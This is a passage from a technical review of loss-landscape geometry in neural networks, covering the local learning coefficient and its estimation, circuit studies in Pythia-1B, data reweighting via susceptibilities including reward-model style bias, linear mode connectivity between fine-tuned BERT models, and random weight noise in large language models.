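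### Why curvature can miscount

The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings compute the same function. Classical statistical theory doesn't fit these models because it assumes a single best setting, with the loss curving upward in every direction around it.

In Watanabe's theory, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε goes to zero. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), so halving ε divides the volume by about 2^λ. The LLC measures how quickly the volume shrinks as ε decreases, while Scherlis and Belrose's local volume is the size of such a region at one value of ε.

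The LLC is easy to work out for some losses with two weights:

| Loss | Area of the low-loss region shrinks like | LLC | Half the number of curved directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | ε | 1 | 1 |
| (u + v)² | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| u² + v⁴ | ε^(3/4) | 3/4 | 1/2 |

For the loss u² + v², the region with loss below ε is a disc of radius √ε and area πε. The loss (u + v)² depends only on the sum of the weights, so increasing u and decreasing v by the same amount leaves it unchanged. The region is then a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. In both cases, half the number of nonzero Hessian eigenvalues gives the correct exponent of ε.

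That count fails for u² + v⁴. The Hessian has a zero eigenvalue along v, as if v didn't affect the loss, but v can only reach ε^(1/4) before the loss exceeds the limit. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the range of u a hundredfold and the range of v tenfold, so the area shrinks a thousandfold.

The LLC also doesn't depend on how steep the constrained directions are. The earlier two-weight network, with curvatures 100 and 1, has an LLC of 1, the same as u² + v². Smooth, reversible changes of variable also leave the LLC unchanged, so the rescaling objection that Dinh and colleagues raised against sharpness doesn't apply to it. Estimates of the LLC, however, are not fully invariant to these changes.

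### The trade between loss and complexity

In Bayesian learning, the probability of ending near a solution depends on both its loss and its LLC. With n training examples and an average loss L, the negative logarithm of this probability is, up to smaller terms and a constant, the free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

Solutions with lower free energy are more likely. Suppose a simple solution has loss 0.11 and an LLC of 50, and a complex one has loss 0.10 and an LLC of 100. With 10,000 examples, the complex solution's total loss is 100 lower but its complexity penalty is about 460 higher, so the simple solution is more likely. With 100,000 examples, its total loss is 1,000 lower and its penalty is about 576 higher, so the complex solution is more likely. The switch happens at roughly 55,000 examples.

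When two solutions have equal loss, Bayesian learning favors the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet (2026) acknowledge in *Patterning* that gradient training may not follow this rule, since the theorem covers only Bayesian learning. In the experiments with random weights in the previous section, the two kinds of learning agreed in some settings and differed in others.

### Estimating the LLC by noisy sampling

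Nobody can measure the volume directly in a large network. Edmund Lau and colleagues introduced the usual estimator, which relies on a sampler called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The sampler starts at the trained weights w* and takes many small steps. Each step combines a downhill push, random noise and a pull back towards w*. If it works as intended, it visits weights w with a probability proportional to

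exp(−τL(w) − ‖w − w*‖²/(2r²))

The inverse temperature τ sets how strongly sampling favors low loss, and r sets how far the weights can spread despite the pull. The estimated LLC is τ times the average rise in loss over the visited weights.

Multiplying the average rise in loss by τ makes the estimate a weighted count of directions. Without the pull toward the trained weights, the sampled weights have variance 1/(τμ) along a direction of curvature μ. The average rise in loss along that direction is then ½μ × 1/(τμ) = 1/(2τ). Multiplying by τ gives one half, so every curved direction adds one half to the estimate, however steep it is. A direction where the loss rises as the fourth power of distance adds one quarter.

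With the pull, a direction of curvature μ adds only

½ × τr²μ / (1 + τr²μ)

For the two-weight network with curvatures 100 and 1, the estimate is 0.995 when τr² is 100, close to the true LLC of 1. When τr² is 0.001, the estimate is only 0.046, and nearly all of that comes from the steep direction. At this setting, the loss barely affects where the sampler goes, and the estimate is roughly τ times average-case sharpness. The estimator therefore either counts constrained directions or adds up their curvatures, depending on the settings.

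### Stages of learning in small transformers

Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked the estimated LLC of a transformer with two attention layers and about three million weights while it learned to predict text. They divided training into stages at the points where the LLC curve leveled off, then examined what the model could do in each stage.

The model first learned bigrams, meaning which token tends to follow the current one, and then longer common phrases. It then formed previous-token heads, which are attention heads that look one position back, and after that induction heads, which continue repeated phrases. For example, if "the cat" appeared earlier and the text now reads "the", an induction head raises the probability of "cat". The estimated LLC rose during most of these stages but fell slightly while the previous-token heads were forming. In small transformers that learned linear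 regression from examples in the prompt, the LLC also separated an early stage, in which the model did not use the examples, from a later one in which it did.

In a follow-up study, George Wang, Hoogland and others varied the weights of one attention head at a time while keeping the rest fixed. Heads with the same role, such as induction heads, had similar LLC curves over training.

These studies support a link between the LLC and the formation of abilities, but only in models small enough for researchers to know what their parts do. The researchers also identified the stages after training had finished. The free energy formula explains why a Bayesian learner should jump to more complex solutions as its data grow. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) describes such jumps in ordinary gradient training as an empirical finding without a mature theory.

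### Estimates for models with billions of weights

Urdshals and colleagues tested whether LLC estimates remain meaningful in Pythia, a family of open language models with public checkpoints (copies saved throughout training). A solution with a low LLC should tolerate imprecise weights, so they rounded each model's weights to a limited set of values and found the smallest set that kept the rise in loss below 0.5.

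In models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, checkpoints with higher LLC estimates needed finer rounding. The relation was nearly linear over much of training, with an R² of at least 0.98, although the fits left out some checkpoints. Training time could explain most of this agreement, because both the LLC estimate and the required precision rise during training in most of the models, and plotting precision against the training step gives similar curves.

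The absolute values are also doubtful. The estimates were in the hundreds even for models with billions of weights, which Urdshals and colleagues call unrealistic. They change with the inverse temperature, so they are useful for comparing checkpoints only under fixed settings. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on a high-end GPU.

### A bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

A stronger test compares the geometry with a mechanism that researchers have identified by other means. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ran such a test on Pythia-1B in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied all 154 released checkpoints and all 144 of the model's components, which are 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs (blocks that process each text position separately).

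The task was to close nested brackets of four types in the right order. The final model ranked the correct closing bracket first at 59.5 percent of the scored positions. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which were often legal continuations. When Ji and colleagues considered only the four closing brackets, the model ranked the correct one first 86 percent of the time.

The researchers found the circuit by changing components' outputs and observing the effect on the model's predictions, without using any geometry. They assigned 26 components to five stages, which encode the brackets, track which ones are open, retrieve the required type, map it to a closing bracket and shape the final prediction. As a check, they removed the part of the signal that represents the open brackets, and accuracy fell from 61.4 to 14.8 percent. Removing random parts of the same size left it near 60 percent.

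They then measured each component's causal effect and Fisher trace at each checkpoint. The causal effect was the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the component's output. The Fisher trace was the total curvature of the KL landscape along the component's own weights. For each component, they correlated the changes in the two measures from one checkpoint to the next, after adjusting for the model's loss, the scale of its weights and the training step. The median correlation across components was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97 percent of them.

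Such a correlation could arise because each component's curvature follows its own role, or because the whole model changes at once. Ji and colleagues therefore also paired each component's geometry with the causal effects of other components:

| Geometric measure | Its own causal effect | Median effect across the model | A random other component's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
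| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Sensitivity to scaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The Fisher trace correlated with the model's median effect almost as strongly as with the component's own effect, so most of the 0.51 correlation reflects a trend shared across components. A smaller part is specific to individual components, because for 82 percent of them the trace correlated more strongly with their own effect than with a typical other component's. The correlation was only slightly higher inside the circuit (0.56) than outside it (0.49).

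Sensitivity to output scaling is highly specific to each component, but it is nearly the same as the causal effect. The sensitivity measures what happens when the component's output changes slightly, while the causal effect measures what happens when that output drops to zero. After Ji and colleagues adjusted for this sensitivity, the Fisher trace had almost no correlation with causal effect.

The count of constrained directions is the LLC estimate at a large τr², calculated from the curvature alone. It tracked causal changes outside the circuit (0.47) but hardly at all within it (0.09). Ji and colleagues explain that circuit components became more important because directions that were already constrained became stronger, which increases total curvature but not the count. A count of directions can therefore miss the growth of an ability whose circuit already exists.

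Geometric measures can also fail to reflect redundancy. The eight heads in the model's first layer do overlapping work, so removing all of them together does far more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one separately. Changes in their summed Fisher traces correlated with the summed effects of the separate removals (0.71) but not with the effect of removing all eight together (0.03).

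At the final checkpoint, the ranking of components by LLC estimate had a correlation of 0.64 with their ranking by causal effect on the synthetic brackets. On brackets in natural text, for which Ji and colleagues had not identified a circuit, the correlation was 0.16. These correlations also depend on how the weight changes are scaled. They rose to 0.86 and 0.56 when every weight could move by the same small absolute amount, instead of in proportion to the typical size of the weights in its matrix.

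### When the sampler leaves the region

The LLC describes the loss landscape immediately around a solution, so an estimate should come from weights at which the model still behaves the same way. Ji and colleagues set explicit limits, including a KL divergence of at most 0.02 and a change in accuracy of at most two percentage points.

Under standard settings, every SGLD run ended outside the region. The sampler typically moved the weights by three to seven times their usual size, depending on the step size. With the smaller step size, the estimated LLC was negative in at least 21 of 24 tests, although a true LLC can't be negative. The sampler's downhill steps had in effect trained the model further on the test batch, which lowered the loss below its starting value.

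Ji and colleagues had used other settings for a sweep of every component. Under those settings, the full model's average loss rose from 1.4 to 10.6. Guessing uniformly among all tokens would give about 10.8, so an average over such weights mostly describes models that no longer work.

Strengthening the pull about 7,000 times would keep the sampler close enough to the trained weights, but the loss would then hardly affect its path. Its samples would reflect only the prior, the random spread that the noise and the pull produce on their own.

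To avoid both problems, Ji and colleagues drew small random weight changes directly, discarded those outside the region and reweighted the rest by their loss. For larger values of τ, they calculated the curvature part of the estimate from the Fisher eigenvalues. Their tests don't directly cover the estimates by Urdshals and colleagues, who used a different version of SGLD and different settings.

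Over training, the estimates from SGLD's distant samples still correlated with how easily a simple linear model could read the distance to the last unmatched bracket from Pythia's internal activity (median correlation 0.46). None of the local measures did. The correlation almost disappeared for changes between neighboring checkpoints, so it doesn't show when the ability formed. But it suggests that an SGLD estimate can be useful even when it isn't an accurate estimate of the LLC.

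### What the LLC adds to curvature

In theory, the LLC accounts for directions like v in u² + v⁴, which the Hessian misses because the curvature along v is zero at the minimum. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that the effects of such directions were tiny close to the trained weights. At a τr² of 10,000, the part of the estimate not explained by curvature was typically about 0.03 percent of the total. The corresponding fourth-order term also did not identify important components, because it mostly followed a trend shared across components.

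At the lower setting that Ji and colleagues used to compare components at the final checkpoint, the LLC estimate ranked them almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, with a rank correlation of 0.997. At higher settings, the estimate gives different information from the Fisher trace because it starts to count directions instead of adding up curvatures. But each tenfold increase in τr² between 10,000 and a million still raised the count about fourfold, because Pythia's curvatures range from large to almost zero without a gap. The number of constrained directions therefore depends on how much curvature a direction must have to be called constrained.

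These results come from one model and one synthetic task, and higher-order effects could matter more in whole-model estimates or in smaller networks. For single components in a model of this size, however, the Fisher eigenvalues contain nearly all the information in the LLC estimate.

### Using the landscape to choose training data

If the geometry of the loss landscape affects which solution training finds, then changing the geometry should change the solution. A natural way to do this is to change the training data, since the data determine the landscape. Wang and Murfet call this approach patterning. It is part of a wider alignment program that a later section covers.

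Patterning relies on susceptibilities. A susceptibility measures how some property of the model, such as its loss on a certain test, would respond if one training example counted slightly more. To estimate it, researchers sample weights near the trained ones and compute

susceptibility = −Cov(property, loss on the example − average training loss)

If the property tends to be high at the sampled weights where the example's loss is unusually high, counting the example more heavily should lower the property. The loss kernel, introduced by Maxwell Adam and colleagues, applies the same idea to pairs of examples. Two examples are similar under this kernel if their losses rise and fall together across the sampled weights.

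Given the susceptibilities for all training examples, one can calculate the smallest reweighting of the data that should produce a desired change in the model. The calculation assumes that the model responds in proportion to the change in the data, which is accurate only for small changes.

Wang and Murfet first used this method to control induction heads in the three-million-parameter transformer that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. They used susceptibilities to find tokens that complete a repeated phrase. When they gave these tokens zero weight in training, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. When they gave them four times the normal weight, the heads formed sooner, and there were often three instead of the usual one or two. The experiment confirms that the reweighting works, but a researcher could have guessed the same intervention without any geometry, because induction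 heads predict the tokens that complete repeated phrases.

Their second experiment is a better test of the LLC. They trained small transformers to judge whether a string of parentheses was valid. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in an invalid order. A model could therefore get every training example right either by counting the two symbols or by checking that they nest properly. Tests on the missing strings showed which rule it had learned.

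Since both rules fit the data perfectly, the free energy formula favors the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find examples that should raise the LLC of one rule more than the other's, and made more of them. They then trained 100 new models on each dataset:

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the missing strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| Extra strings that are almost nested | 0.004 |
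| Extra strings with almost equal counts | 0.497 |

An accuracy near 0 means the models counted, and one near 1 means they checked nesting. The almost-nested strings raised the LLC of the nesting rule, as intended, and all 100 models learned to count. Both rules classify every added string the same way, so the new data didn't show which rule was wanted.

The push towards nesting was weaker and worked in an unplanned way. Wang and Murfet chose strings with almost equal counts because they expected these to raise the LLC of the counting rule. Instead, the LLC fell for both rules. It fell further for nesting, so the difference between the LLCs still changed in the intended direction, and more models learned to nest. This supports the prediction that more models learn a rule when its LLC falls relative to the other's, but it also shows that predictions based on susceptibilities can be wrong about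 how a large change in data will affect each rule's LLC.

### Reducing bias in a reward model

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a reward model with nine billion weights. Reward models score answers so that developers can train chatbots to give better ones, but they often give higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers, even when these are wrong. The researchers computed susceptibilities for 74,508 pairs of answers in the training data, reweighted the pairs and trained the model again. They swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the roughly 5 percent of pairs whose calculated weight was negative.

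The table gives the model's accuracy at picking the better answer on RM-Bench, averaged over five training runs:

| Test pairs | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Worse answer is longer or more formatted | 42.4 | 56.6 |
| Both answers have the same style | 70.6 | 69.1 |
| Better answer is longer or more formatted | 87.6 | 73.6 |

The style bias shrank considerably, but the model became no better at judging content, since accuracy fell slightly when both answers had the same style. When style favored the worse answer, accuracy rose by 36 points for chat but hardly at all for code.

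The researchers used RM-Bench both as the target for the reweighting and as the test, so the improvement was not measured on unseen data. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on a second benchmark, which they had consulted when choosing their settings.

Reweighting also sharply reduced accuracy on safety-related requests that a chatbot should answer, from 96.3 to 52.2 percent on the pairs where style favored the better answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed the cause with a further experiment. A more detailed target, which treated each subject area separately, gave a smaller gain of 10.2 points on the hardest pairs but raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points. It lowered the score on the second benchmark by 4.3 points.

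The susceptibilities contained more than a preference for short answers. Reweighting the pairs by length alone overcorrected the bias and reduced performance on the second benchmark much more than reweighting by susceptibility did. Pair weights computed on the nine-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in the 2-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions, and partly reduced it in a model from a different family. This suggests that the pair weights reflect properties of the training pairs as well as the landscape of one network.

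## Straight-line paths between models and the rules they use

Two models can get the same test score by following different rules. In one collection of text classifiers, averaging the weights of two models that used different rules tended to raise the loss, while averaging two that used similar rules did not. This pattern does not always hold, because averaging can also raise the loss when two networks are identical except for the order of their neurons, and models with different rules can sometimes be averaged without any rise. Nobody appears to have repeated the finding on a modern large language model.

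### Barriers, lines and curves

To see what lies between two models with weights θ_A and θ_B, researchers mix the weights in varying proportions and measure the loss of each mixture. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which a mixture's loss exceeds the same mixture of the two end losses:

barrier = max over α from 0 to 1 of [L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B)]

If the ends have losses of 0.4 and 0.6 and the midpoint has a loss of 0.9, the barrier is at least 0.4. Two models are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is close to zero ("mode" here means a trained, low-loss solution). Some papers, including *BUMP* (2026), subtract the plain average of the end losses, which gives the same result when those losses are equal.

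The loss can rise in the middle of a line between two models even when the line has no barrier. Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points are 0.50, 0.30, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.50. No point is higher than the ends, so the barrier is zero, but the loss rises by 0.15 between the two points at 0.30. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) introduced the convexity gap to measure such rises. It is the largest barrier on any segment of the line, which is 0.15 in this example.

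Curved low-loss paths are much easier to find than straight ones because researchers can adjust their shape. A common choice is (1 − t)²θ_A + 2t(1 − t)θ_M + t²θ_B, where t runs from 0 to 1 and the extra point θ_M is trained to keep the loss low along the way. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) derive from earlier theorems that, with enough weights, some continuous low-loss path joins any two solutions, even if the two rely on entirely different features of the input. The existence of a curved path therefore can't show whether two models use the same rule.

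### When a straight line stays low

Straight lines between separately trained networks usually cross a high loss barrier. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) describes two situations in which the barrier tends to disappear.

If two training runs branch off from the same partly trained network, a straight line of low loss often joins their final weights. Fine-tuning from one pretrained model is a common example. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) fine-tuned copies of CLIP on different tiny sets of labeled images and found no loss barrier between them on the lines it sampled.

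The other is matching the order of the neurons. Suppose a network with two hidden relu units computes relu(w₁x) + relu(w₂x). It outputs |x| whether its weights (w₁, w₂) are (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Halfway between these settings, both weights are zero, and the network outputs zero for every input. If the target is |x|, the loss is half the squared error, and the inputs are 1 and −1, the barrier between these two equivalent networks is 0.5. Swapping the two units of one network makes the weights identical and removes the barrier.

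Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues searched for such reorderings in trained networks, and *BUMP* reports that they reached a zero barrier after aligning one network's neurons with the other's. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) likewise says that linear connectivity typically fails in the raw weights but often appears after accounting for symmetries. Some architectures, such as mixture-of-experts models, have extra parts to match. These models send each input through a few of many subnetworks, and *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) matches the order of those subnetworks too.

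In transformers, reordering is not enough, because attention layers also allow the continuous changes of coordinates described in the section on sharpness. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extended the definition of connectivity to cover symmetries beyond reordering. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, then applied the idea to public models with up to seven billion weights. In each of their Pythia pairs, one model was trained on a large text collection and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed.

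Making the two models' weights as similar as possible did not lower the barrier. For Pythia-1B, it was 4.60 before this matching and 4.75 after. Li and Shen therefore trained the changes of coordinates to lower the loss along the line, while keeping each end model's outputs unchanged. This cut the barrier to 0.23 for Pythia-1B, from 3.74 to 0.18 for Pythia-6.9B, and from 8.10 to 1.53 for a pair of OLMo models with seven billion weights.

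These low barriers overstate how well the aligned models mix. Li and Shen trained the alignment on Wikipedia text and measured the barrier on held-out text from the same source. A tenth of the way along the Pythia-6.9B line, the mixtures predict that text better than either original model does, so a barrier measured from the original models misses part of the rise in the middle. Their published figures imply a convexity gap of at least 0.48, against a barrier of 0.18. The mixtures also lose abilities. On one science test, the original Pythia-1B answered 83.9 percent of the questions correctly and the aligned mixture answered 64.4 percent. On another, the scores were 56.7 and 37.2 percent.

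### Equal scores, different rules

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* that models with nearly equal test scores can use different rules. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, to judge whether the first sentence implies the second. The runs differed only in the random seed. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on ordinary test pairs, and any two agreed on 93.1 percent of the labels on average.

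McCoy and colleagues then tested the 100 models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which shortcuts fail. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the same words appear in both sentences will predict that it does. On pairs like this one, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent across the models. On all the pairs designed so that word overlap gives the wrong answer, it ranged from 5 to 55 percent, where guessing would give 50.

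They suggested that the loss landscape contains many minima that training is equally likely to reach, so small chance differences determine which one a run reaches, but they did not measure the landscape. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness did not distinguish BERT models that differed in this way.

### Clusters of text classifiers

Juneja and colleagues measured the convexity gap between every pair of the same 100 models, using ordinary MNLI test examples and 11 points on each line. They then grouped the models so that gaps within a group were small. This produced two clusters, one with only 12 models. They did the same with 100 BERT models that judge whether two questions on the website Quora are duplicates (QQP), and with 48 that judge whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

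The table compares the clusters' average scores, which are accuracies for MNLI, F1 scores for QQP and Matthews correlations for CoLA. F1 scores and Matthews correlations both equal 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Task | Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Ordinary pairs | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI | Pairs that defeat word overlap | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP | Ordinary pairs | 0.879 | 0.872 |
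| QQP | Pairs with rearranged words | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA | Sentences from familiar sources | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA | Sentences from new sources | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The MNLI result is the strongest. The best of the 12 models in the smaller cluster scored only about 16 percent on the word-overlap pairs. Another type of test pair suggests that the clusters differ in the rule they use as well as in quality. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept", but a model that treats every complete clause as true will predict that it does. Models that avoided this error tended to be in the smaller cluster. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger cluster uses sentence structure, sometimes wrongly, while the smaller one treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words. The larger cluster still handles structure poorly, since its score of 30.1 percent is well below chance.

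The other two tasks give weaker support. On QQP, the clusters separate cleanly on ordinary pairs, but on the rearranged pairs they overlap and differ by only 0.012. The barriers might therefore reflect a small difference in ordinary accuracy. Juneja and colleagues accept that word order may not be what separates the QQP clusters. On CoLA, the smaller "cluster" is a single model that did better than the other 47 on sentences from new sources.

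On MNLI, a model's position relative to the two clusters predicted its word-overlap score much better than sharpness did. The strength of the correlation was at least 0.65 with convexity gaps and 0.49 with plain barrier heights. Juneja and colleagues show these in plots without listing individual values. Convexity gaps computed on the training data also worked, so the method needs no special test set. However, the plain distance between two models' weights also gave strong, predictive clusters. Distance and barriers are related, and it is unclear which matters more.

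For QQP, they also tracked the clusters during fine-tuning. Some models near the boundary drifted from the smaller cluster to the larger one, but models near the center of either cluster moved further in. This suggests that a model's final rule might be predictable partway through training, though they did not test such a forecast. A forecast would require a collection of models, because the clusters are found by comparing models with each other. Comparing 100 models took 114 GPU-hours, even with a network as small as BERT.

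The clusters also depend on how the models were trained. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. Its fine-tuned copies did better on the word-overlap pairs and formed no clear clusters, although the barriers between them were about as large as those between BERT's copies. BERT's clusters largely vanished when Juneja and colleagues trained the new output layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network.

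### Planted cues in images

Lubana and colleagues controlled which rules a network could learn by adding a small box to CIFAR-10 images, in a position that revealed the correct label. A network can then classify an image either by finding the box or by recognizing the object, and networks tend to use the box because it is easier. Moving the box, removing it or swapping the image behind it shows which cue a network relies on. Lubana and colleagues call two networks "mechanistically similar" if the same set of such changes leaves the loss unaffected in each.

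They trained convolutional networks on images with and without the boxes. Simple curved paths between the networks kept the loss low, but straight lines did not, even after neuron matching. From this and similar experiments, they conjectured that if no low-loss line joins two solutions, after accounting for every symmetry of the architecture, the solutions must be mechanistically dissimilar. They proved this only for a network with one hidden layer and simplified data.

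Further support came from taking networks that relied on the box and fine-tuning them on images without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the box when it was present. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two networks and the fine-tuned one stopped relying on the box. But a large learning rate also moves the weights further, which could cause the barrier and the change of rule independently of each other.

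To test the connection more directly, Lubana and colleagues added a term to the training loss that raises the loss along the straight line between the new network and the original towards a set value. A second term makes the network represent images similarly with and without the box. The table shows accuracy for networks trained on data where 60 percent of images had a box, then fine-tuned on 2,500 images without boxes. In the last row, an answer counts as correct if it matches the label the box indicates.

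| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | With the added terms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7 | 74.1 |
| Box in the position for the label | 98.4 | 71.5 |
| Box in a random position | 23.6 | 73.4 |
| Box kept, image replaced | 83.4 | 8.8 |

The network with the added terms ignored the box almost completely but scored 1.6 points lower on images without one. The added terms intervene on the geometry, and the behavior changed as predicted. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the barrier, because the term that aligns the representations also penalizes reliance on the box directly. Lubana and colleagues found that both terms were needed.

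### Does a barrier imply a different rule?

A barrier between two models' raw weights doesn't imply that they behave differently. The two networks that compute the absolute value of x have a barrier between them and behave identically. The conjecture avoids this counterexample by requiring that no symmetry can remove the barrier, but that condition is hard to check because a failed search for an alignment doesn't show that none exists. If Li and Shen had only matched the weights of the two Pythia-1B models without looking at the loss, they would have concluded that the models were far apart, but a better search lowered the barrier twentyfold. The same difficulty makes the conjecture hard to refute, since anyone can attribute an apparent counterexample to a symmetry that the search missed.

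Models fine-tuned from one pretrained network are easier to compare because their neurons start in the same order. Juneja and colleagues ran a matching algorithm on their BERT models and found the neurons were already aligned. They therefore think the clusters are probably real, but acknowledge that a reordering they didn't find could join them. They did not try the continuous changes of coordinates that mattered so much for Pythia.

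The absence of a barrier is even weaker evidence. Suppose two input features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the training data and both equal the correct answer. One linear model outputs x₁ and another outputs x₂. Every mixture of the two outputs αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂, which is also correct on the training data, so the barrier is zero. On new data with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this exception and argue that it requires two rules of similar complexity. The exception is still a serious limit, because two equally simple rules may be the ones a developer most needs to tell apart.

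Behavior can also change gradually along the line between two trained models. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a study of merging fine-tuned models that make decisions from text, compared two runs that disagreed on 8.3 percent of decisions. The model at the midpoint was a blend of the two, disagreeing with one on 4.2 percent of decisions and with the other on 4.7 percent. A single cluster also contains a range of behavior. Even in the BERT cluster that relied on word overlap, loss on the word-overlap pairs was lower between two trained models than at either one.

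The choice of data explains much of this. Researchers usually compute barriers on ordinary data, where both rules give the right answer. A barrier means that mixtures of the two models' weights fail on those data. Whether they fail depends on how the network combines its weights, which is only indirectly related to how either model behaves on unusual inputs.

### Evidence from newer models

Recent studies of larger or different models test parts of this picture, but none tests whether barriers separate models with different rules.

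In August 2026 Yao and colleagues showed that curved paths of low training loss also connect one pair of diffusion models that generate pictures of flowers and one pair of small models that match images with captions. They moved the weights from one model towards the other a few layers at a time, retraining after every step. The flower pictures made by models along the path were generally worse than those from the two ends, so behavior can deteriorate even when the loss stays almost constant. Juneja and colleagues had found something similar with BERT models from different clusters. Models along the curve between them did badly on the word-overlap pairs.

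In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tested whether training runs that produce the same behavior are connected. They used 18 language models with up to about 27 billion weights and nine behaviors, such as answering in a given language or persona. They froze each model's weights and trained only one vector per layer, which is added to the model's internal activity for every input. On the straight line between two separately trained solutions for the same behavior, the weakest point typically kept 99 percent of the improvement, measured on the behavior itself instead of the loss. This supports the idea that similar behavior is associated with linear connectivity. But the trained vectors have far fewer dimensions than the full weights, and the study did not test whether a barrier separates solutions that fit the same data by different rules.

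Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found a pretraining result that closely parallels McCoy and colleagues'. They pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the random seed, and the final losses fell within a 5 percent band. After fine-tuning on a new task, accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of cities ranged from 7 to 50 percent, and the pretraining seed mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed. Training two poor models to imitate a good model's internal activity raised their accuracy to 27 and 28 percent, while training them to imitate its outputs left their accuracy near 7 percent. The difference was therefore in how the models represented the cities, which was barely visible in their outputs on ordinary text. Yang and Park did not measure barriers, which would require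 aligning the models first because each started from different random weights.

The evidence for clustering still comes from BERT. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) revisited the question by connecting parts of one model to parts of another, but it used the same 100 MNLI models. Juneja and colleagues did not find the clusters in RoBERTa, the closest to a newer model that they tried. A proper replication would fine-tune many copies of one large language model on data that fit two rules, measure the gaps between the copies, and only then test which rule each copy had learned. Research on emergent misalignment describes narrow and general solutions, which could serve as the two rules.

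## What random weight changes do to large language models

Adding a little random noise to every weight of a large language model barely affects its benchmark scores, but the scores collapse once the noise passes a certain level. Larger models tolerate more noise. Some noisy copies score higher than the original, which suggested that many models specialized for particular tasks lie close to the trained weights. But adding random biases to the outputs of an unchanged model raises scores by about as much, so the higher scores alone don't establish that such specialized models exist.

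### Adding noise to every weight

The experiment resembles measuring average-case sharpness, with a benchmark score in place of the loss. Researchers add a separate random number to each weight, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, and run a benchmark on the altered model. They repeat this with larger values of σ and plot the score against σ.

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025), originally titled *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, includes such plots for general knowledge, mathematics, coding and the refusal of harmful requests. Each score stayed level at first and then dropped steeply. Peng and colleagues had found the same shape for refusals, but general ability declined gradually in their models, so a level stretch may not appear in every model and test.

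Chen and colleagues describe these regions as nested basins. Pretraining creates a wide basin of basic abilities, and fine-tuning creates smaller ones inside it for skills such as math, coding and safety. A model whose weights drift out of a smaller basin would then lose that skill but keep its more basic abilities.

Larger models had wider basins, across a range of 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Such comparisons are only approximate, because the effect of the same noise depends on how a network's weights are scaled, as in the rescaling examples for sharpness.

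### Most directions and the worst one

A modest random sample of directions can support a claim about most of them, even in a space with billions of dimensions. Suppose 29 randomly chosen directions all leave the score intact. If at most 90 percent of all directions left it intact, the probability of this result would be no more than 0.9²⁹, or about 5 percent. We could therefore be 95 percent confident that more than 90 percent of directions leave the score intact.

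Chen and colleagues call the landscape along such random directions the "most-case" landscape. They report that over 90 percent of directions form a basin at a noise level of 0.01 in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. They tested this claim only on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, so it applies to refusals and not to every ability. The paper also gives inconsistent noise levels for its basins (0.003, 0.01 and 0.03), and in one of its tables the coding score has already fallen to zero at 0.006.

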